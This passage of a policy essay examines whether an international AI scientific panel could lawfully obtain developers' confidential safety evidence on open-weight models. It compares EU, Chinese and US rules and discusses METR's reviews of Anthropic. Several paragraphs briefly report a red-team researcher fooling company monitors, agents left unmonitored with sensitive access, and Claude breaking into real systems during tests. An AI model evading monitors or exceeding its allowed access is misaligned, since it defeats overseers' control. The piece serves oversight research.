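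This procedure answers a common objection to giving scientists confidential access, that a large committee can't keep secrets. It also leaves the developer less freedom to send only flattering results than voluntary disclosure would, because the developer must respond to the Commission's request and faces fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

But the AI Office can refuse to ask the developer for documents, or refuse to share the ones it receives. The requirement to show that a task is impossible without certain documents could be hard to meet, because the rapporteur may not know which documents exist. The regulation describes access to material that the Commission requests for the panel's task, but not automatic access to Model Reports that the AI Office already holds, so a rapporteur who wanted Mistral's report might have to go through all seven steps to see it.

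A simple majority of the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to investigate. The Commission can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, possibly with access to the model's source code. The panel is only six months old, so it's too early to judge how well these arrangements work.

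### What DeepSeek and Alibaba file in China

Chinese regulators get evidence before a service opens to the public, which is earlier than the EU's deadline. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots, which DeepSeek and Alibaba both offer in China.

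The filing includes the company's assessment of its own security, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, publishes the names of approved services but not their filings.

The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users. The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringements of other people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse. These content rules are demanding, and some of the questions may well concern weapons or crime. But the standard doesn't require a company to disable the model's refusals and then measure how much it could help someone grow a pathogen.

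Releasing weights alone probably doesn't trigger the filing. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to that public. DeepSeek and Alibaba have to file because they run their own chatbots. DeepSeek assesses open weights separately under its own policy, so that policy is closer to what a panel needs than the government filing is.

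Chinese developers may report to their government instead of the public, but these reports are probably mostly about harmful content. The filing rules give little reason to think the authorities have much information about dangerous capabilities, although they can ask for more during inspections or in private.

### What American states and the White House require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines public and confidential disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Huxiu notes that the total includes operations used for later retraining. Meta easily meets the revenue test. DeepSeek's V3 would be far below the computing threshold.

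A covered developer must publish a safety framework. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. They also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports.

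The confidential summaries cover risks from internal use, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but not what outsiders might do with published weights. Evidence on that belongs in the public report, where the company can redact it. California may therefore receive less unpublished evidence than the EU does about the same open-weight model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's law goes further, according to a Huxiu column, by naming a model's development as well as its deployment as a trigger for regulation. According to the same column, the core disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment, and the laws cover earlier work indirectly through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

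Audits are also central to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that Meta and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the six. An auditor could see records that Meta's safety reports omit, such as the internal drafts behind its thresholds. But the standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so it is hard to say how thorough the first audits will be.

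### Could any of this evidence lawfully reach an international panel?

The EU holds the most relevant evidence but has little freedom to share it. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission and national governments exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The UN's scientific panel does not fit that description because it is neither a regulator nor part of a country. The AI Office also could not easily collect evidence for the panel, because it may request only data it strictly needs for its own work and must delete the data when that need ends.

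Personal connections don't get around this. Bengio helped write the Code and has a leading role in both international assessments, but these roles don't entitle him to read a Model Report. A member of the EU's panel who later joined the UN's would still have to keep the EU's secrets.

The EU could share conclusions more easily than documents. Article 78 allows authorities to issue warnings, including across borders, and the EU panel publishes the parts of its opinions that aren't confidential. An international panel could learn from such an opinion that three experts had examined a model's biology tests and found them weak, but it would have to trust their judgment without seeing the underlying documents.

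In China, officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential and may not illegally share them. The government could presumably authorise a transfer to a UN body, but that would be a political decision. The filings also contain little about dangerous capabilities. California's law lets the state forward incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the list doesn't include foreign governments or international bodies. An auditor hired under the White House Accord would normally need Meta's permission to share information, since audit contracts usually forbid disclosure to others.

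The simplest route is for the company to send the evidence itself. Article 78 protects a developer's secrets from disclosure by officials, so it shouldn't prevent the developer from sharing its own report. Mistral could send an international panel the same Model Report it sends to the AI Office, with very little extra work. It might first have to remove material that belongs to outside evaluators or that national security law protects. DeepSeek and Alibaba might need their government's approval to make a similar disclosure.

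## Would publication make confidential access by an international panel unnecessary?

A company that releases its weights might refuse to send an international panel any private evidence, and offer to publish a better safety report instead. Its argument would run roughly like this:

1. To judge a model's risks, a panel needs evidence about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the developer's decisions.
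2. A good safety report and the weights supply that evidence.
3. Anyone can check public evidence, but only a few people can check confidential evidence.
4. Confidential access would therefore add little, and readers would have less reason to trust whatever it added.

The argument that publication can replace confidential access is much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because outsiders can rerun many of the tests. But it leaves out some things a panel would want to know, such as what a developer's unreleased models can do and how the developer uses AI in its own work. It also assumes that outsiders can check any result a developer publishes. Anyone with enough computing power can run Cybench on Mistral's open-weight Large 4, but outsiders can't verify a score Meta publishes on its 44 attack-related tasks, because those tasks are private.

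### What publication can and cannot supply

The table covers the case where outside testers are competent and the developer publishes a thorough safety report, which includes scores from a helpful-only version of the model and describes how hard the developer tried to raise them.

| Evidence | A good safety report | The weights | What only confidential access can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of the released model | Yes | Yes | Very little |
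| Helpful-only results | Scores, method and effort | A close substitute, which outsiders must build | Full answers and elicitation logs |
| Hazardous biology findings | Summary scores | Partly, for testers with their own experts and questions | The questions, the answers and the experts' marking |
| Training data | Sources and filtering rules | Almost nothing | Samples of the data and of what the filters removed |
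| Incident and usage records | Summaries of known incidents | Nothing | Logs from the company's own services |
| Release deliberations | The official reasons | Nothing | Drafts, rejected options and internal objections |
| Internal use of models | A summary, if the company is willing | Nothing | Monitoring records and transcripts |
| Unreleased models | A summary, if the company is willing | Nothing | The models and their full test results |

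Publication can replace confidential access for assessing the abilities of a released model. It can nearly do so for helpful-only results too, since outsiders can train away the refusals themselves. The argument is weaker for biology. Meta's experts could not agree on which mistakes would ruin an attack, so a biologist on a panel would want to read the answers from Muse Spark, a closed model, and form an opinion. With an open-weight model, the panel could write its own tasks and collect new answers, but that would take specialists and probably months of work.

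Companies can publish more about internal use and unreleased models than one might expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has sections on unreleased models and on how the company monitors its own staff's use of AI. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which it trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and another in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company willing to publish that could publish most things, but readers still have to assume that it has not left out something worse.

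The table describes the situation after a release. Seeing test results beforehand matters a great deal to a regulator or a government testing institute, which could ask the developer to delay the release. It matters less to the UN's scientific panel, because the weights might have been public for months by the time its next report came out.

### What METR found in Anthropic's private evidence

The best test so far of what private evidence adds involves Anthropic, whose Claude models are all closed. In its August report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed the internal version, which contains material left out of the public version.

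In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

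Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same rating while trusting the monitoring too much. How long the rating is likely to last depends on the reason for it. Good monitoring might keep working for a while as models improve, but limited ability stops being a protection once a more capable model arrives. A panel advising governments about next year's risks would want to know which of the two it was relying on.

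This is only one case, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and did not check the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. That is reassuring about this review, but the public might never hear about one that a company vetoed.

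METR had much more access for two further documents, both published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Again, the private evidence changed a secondary finding but not the main conclusion.

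Some useful findings come from hands-on testing inside the company, which no set of documents would replace. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

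Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal problems that the company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR found a fourth incident in an overlooked set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A promise to publish the transcripts might have had the same effect, but few companies would make that promise.

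METR's private reviews also relied partly on public evidence. In March, after reading an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### What carries over to open-weight models

Nobody monitors a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on the developer's behalf, so learning that DeepSeek's monitors were weak would help a panel judge only the company's hosted service and its internal use of AI.

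The difference between a company's internal and public versions of the same document also applies to open-weight developers. The safety case for releasing weights has to rest mostly on the model's limited abilities, so the nearest equivalent of Anthropic's withheld examples would be a transcript in which a retrained model almost succeeded at a dangerous task. A developer could publish an accurate low score and omit that transcript, in which case readers would know that the model had failed but not how close it came to succeeding.

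Between February and March 2026, Meta took part in a similar arrangement, joining Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside the four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot did not assess a release of weights, but it suggests that Meta can accept an outside evaluator on terms like these.

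### Should readers trust conclusions they cannot check?

The main objection to confidential access is that the public must trust a few people's judgement in a field without settled methods. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify the way an auditor verifies accounts, so evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. In her view, readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its answers to difficult scientific questions.

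Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies learn about each other's methods mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists can join in, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Everyone can judge how good the evaluators are, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

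METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would have lost little by relying on a summary if the evidence had been clear, but second and third opinions would help most when evidence is ambiguous.

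Evaluators have found some partial remedies, and a panel could copy them:

- **Saying what is missing.** METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.
- **Comparing the two versions.** For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR could then tell readers that it considered the redactions justified.
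- **Formal attestations.** Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models under terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Attestations seem especially promising for a panel. A developer could attest that it ran a named biology test on a retrained model on a certain date, without revealing the result. As the disclosure model showed, that alone would let readers infer much more from a missing result. All these remedies show readers how much they are taking on trust, but none lets them dispute the panel's interpretation of the hidden evidence.

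### Does climate science offer a precedent?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known international scientific panel, bases its reports mainly on published research, which critics of confidential access can point to. But the IPCC's procedures (2013) also allow material that "is not published but which is available to experts and reviewers" if its inclusion is fully justified. Contributors must supply copies of any unpublished work they cite, and reviewers can ask to see it.

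Outside reviewers of the IPCC's procedures wanted tighter control of sources that had not been peer-reviewed, including clear flags in the text. The IPCC agreed, and by its 33rd session in 2011 it was adding the recommendation to its procedures. But it has not tried to stop using these sources, and its *Principles and Procedures* notes that such reports from governments and industry "can be crucial".

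The IPCC precedent therefore permits unpublished evidence only if reviewers are allowed to see it. Under the same rule, an AI panel could cite a developer's elicitation log if every expert reviewer could read it. That might be acceptable for a log of hacking tests on a practice network, but the IPCC circulates its drafts so widely that sharing correct answers about growing a pathogen in the same way would be reckless.

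The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until it accepts the report, then publishes them with the reviewers' comments and the replies. An AI panel could likewise keep its deliberations private for a few months. The comparison is less helpful for gathering evidence, because climate scientists can collect much of what they need without an oil company's permission, while only an AI developer has the record of what it knew before it released a model.

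### Capture, staffing and leaks

Even a careful panel might be too close to the companies, or too small to check what they send. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, enough staff, and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

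The point about authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic could veto or redact METR's work. The charge of capture is less certain. METR has since criticised Anthropic's monitoring and questioned whether its models had crossed a threshold, which a captured evaluator might have avoided. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in March, October and November, and outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether the ratings were right each time or METR was too generous.

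A UN panel would have different weaknesses. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about AI's abilities. The panel does not explain how it corrects for this. It names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and its preliminary report includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum has some inside knowledge because she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

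Confidential access could increase or reduce the panel's dependence on developers, depending on who chooses what is shared. If companies chose, the panel would rely on them even more, and readers would find this harder to notice. A panel that could choose what to ask for could look for results that companies had left out.

An international panel with confidential access would still need people to review the material. Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo also has a six-person team at OpenAI for four months. Teams of that size at Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba would require 24 people, while the UN panel has 40 members to cover every subject in its mandate.

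Leaks are a further risk of confidential access. METR (2026) reports two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has increased its spending on security. A UN panel with members and computers in many countries would probably be harder to protect.

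A leak could also do more harm with an open-weight model. If a developer's notes on how to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens leaked from a panel, the developer of a closed model could block the method the same day. No update to an open-weight model would stop people who had already downloaded the weights from using it. Panel members should therefore read such material on the company's premises, or do without it when a score and a description of the method are enough.

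### Who could hold the evidence for the panel?

A panel could limit both leaks and staffing needs by letting a few members read the evidence for everyone else, as the EU's scientific panel does with its rapporteurs. On the UN panel, the other 37 or so members would then put their names to findings they could not check. This would be awkward because the panel's preliminary report already carries the note that "no member endorses every point". The panel could mark these findings separately and state how many members had seen the evidence.

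National institutes could act as intermediaries instead. The UK and US institutes employ staff to run such tests and have already tested a model together. An institute could read a developer's private results, run its own tests and send the panel its conclusions. The panel would have to trust the institute, which answers to a government. DeepSeek is unlikely to send its internal records to the US institute after the American commerce secretary used its earlier findings to promote American AI. Chinese evaluators could do the work for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but other governments might doubt their conclusions for the same reason. If institutes in two rival countries examined the same evidence and agreed, their conclusions would be much more convincing.

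### What proposals for panel design say about access

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a detailed design for the panel in April 2025, four months before the General Assembly settled its terms. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed that 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government write the main report. Four working groups, each including up to three members with industry ties, would support them. A council of 40 member states would approve the report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote.

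Morse and colleagues propose an industry advisory council as the main channel for companies' knowledge. It would meet at least three times a year, comment on drafts and, if its members were unanimous, add footnotes to the final report. They argue that industry has unparalleled information about capabilities and risks, and may share more of it if the meetings are regular. That is plausible for information about general trends, but it seems much less likely that Meta's representative would describe a worrying biology result in front of competitors.

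They also want the working group on capabilities and risks to draw on assessments by national AI institutes, which would suit confidential evidence better. The council of states could be a problem, however, because Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries to sit on it. A damaging finding about Meta or DeepSeek might then need approval from American or Chinese diplomats. Tucker and colleagues see a similar weakness in climate assessment, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The General Assembly did not give the AI panel a council of states.

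Tucker and colleagues' own proposals are mostly about independence:

- a published method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements
- records of the panel's deliberations and of the evidence it receives
- competing scientific views set out side by side, with stated levels of confidence
- full declarations of interests, and a standing committee that can exclude members with conflicts
- pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientific work and the UN office that provides the secretariat

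These are sensible reforms for any panel, but publishing all submitted evidence would rule out confidential submissions. The panel could instead publish a register of who sent what kind of document, when, and whether it changed a conclusion. That would keep most of the benefit, because readers could see how much each finding depended on a company's private evidence.

The companies' agreements with evaluators offer more practical terms for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises "employee-like access" and says evaluators should have relevant expertise and no equity in the company. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A panel should insist on that limit in particular. All these arrangements are voluntary, though, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements already give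 assessors less access than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

A panel may not need access this deep for open-weight models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test, so the panel could limit its confidential requests to records only the developer has.

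### What would open-weight companies gain or lose?

A company that agreed to confidential access would mainly gain credibility. Outsiders have no particular reason to believe DeepSeek's analysis of its safety margins if they can't read it. A statement from panel members that they had read it and found it sound would help, especially with governments that distrust Chinese companies. Mistral might get the same benefit with very little extra work if it already prepares a Model Report for the EU. Whether Alibaba gained credibility would depend on whether it has run serious tests, since the panel would find out if it hadn't.

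These companies also have fewer technical secrets to protect than Anthropic, at least about the models they have released. Training data is more sensitive, partly because its origins can cause legal trouble. A written warning from its own biologists could hurt a company in court if someone later misused the model, so lawyers may well advise against showing the warning to anyone.

A company that has already released the weights has another reason to refuse confidential access. If a panel found that Large 4 was more dangerous than Mistral had believed, Mistral could not recall it, so the company would suffer bad publicity while the public would be hardly any safer. Mistral would lose less by opening its records on the next model before release, when it could still act on what the panel found. A company might also fear being the only one to agree, since the panel would then know about its faults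 and nobody else's. A joint agreement among several developers would reduce that worry.

### Would mandatory publication do more?

A legal duty to publish would probably reveal more about a released model's abilities than voluntary confidential access would. A panel can only ask for results, and the companies with the worst ones are the most likely to refuse. A law could require every developer above a certain size to run a minimum set of tests, including some on a version retrained to be dangerous, and to publish all the scores. Developers would then have much less room to pick favourable tests. Universities, customers and governments without their own testing institutes would get the same evidence as the panel.

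But no international body can impose such a duty, and the European and Californian rules let developers omit a lot from their public reports. A good law would also have to let evaluators keep some test questions private, and someone would need confidential access to check their quality.

Mandatory publication might also make internal records less candid. Staff who expect the public to read their doubts may stop writing them down. Confidential access could have the same effect, though probably a weaker one, because fewer people would read the records and none could quote from them.

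Publication and confidential access could work together. California's law makes developers keep the unredacted versions of their reports. A law could also require them to show those versions to a panel's rapporteurs on request. A developer would then write its public report knowing that someone might compare it with the unredacted version, which could improve the report even if the panel rarely asked.
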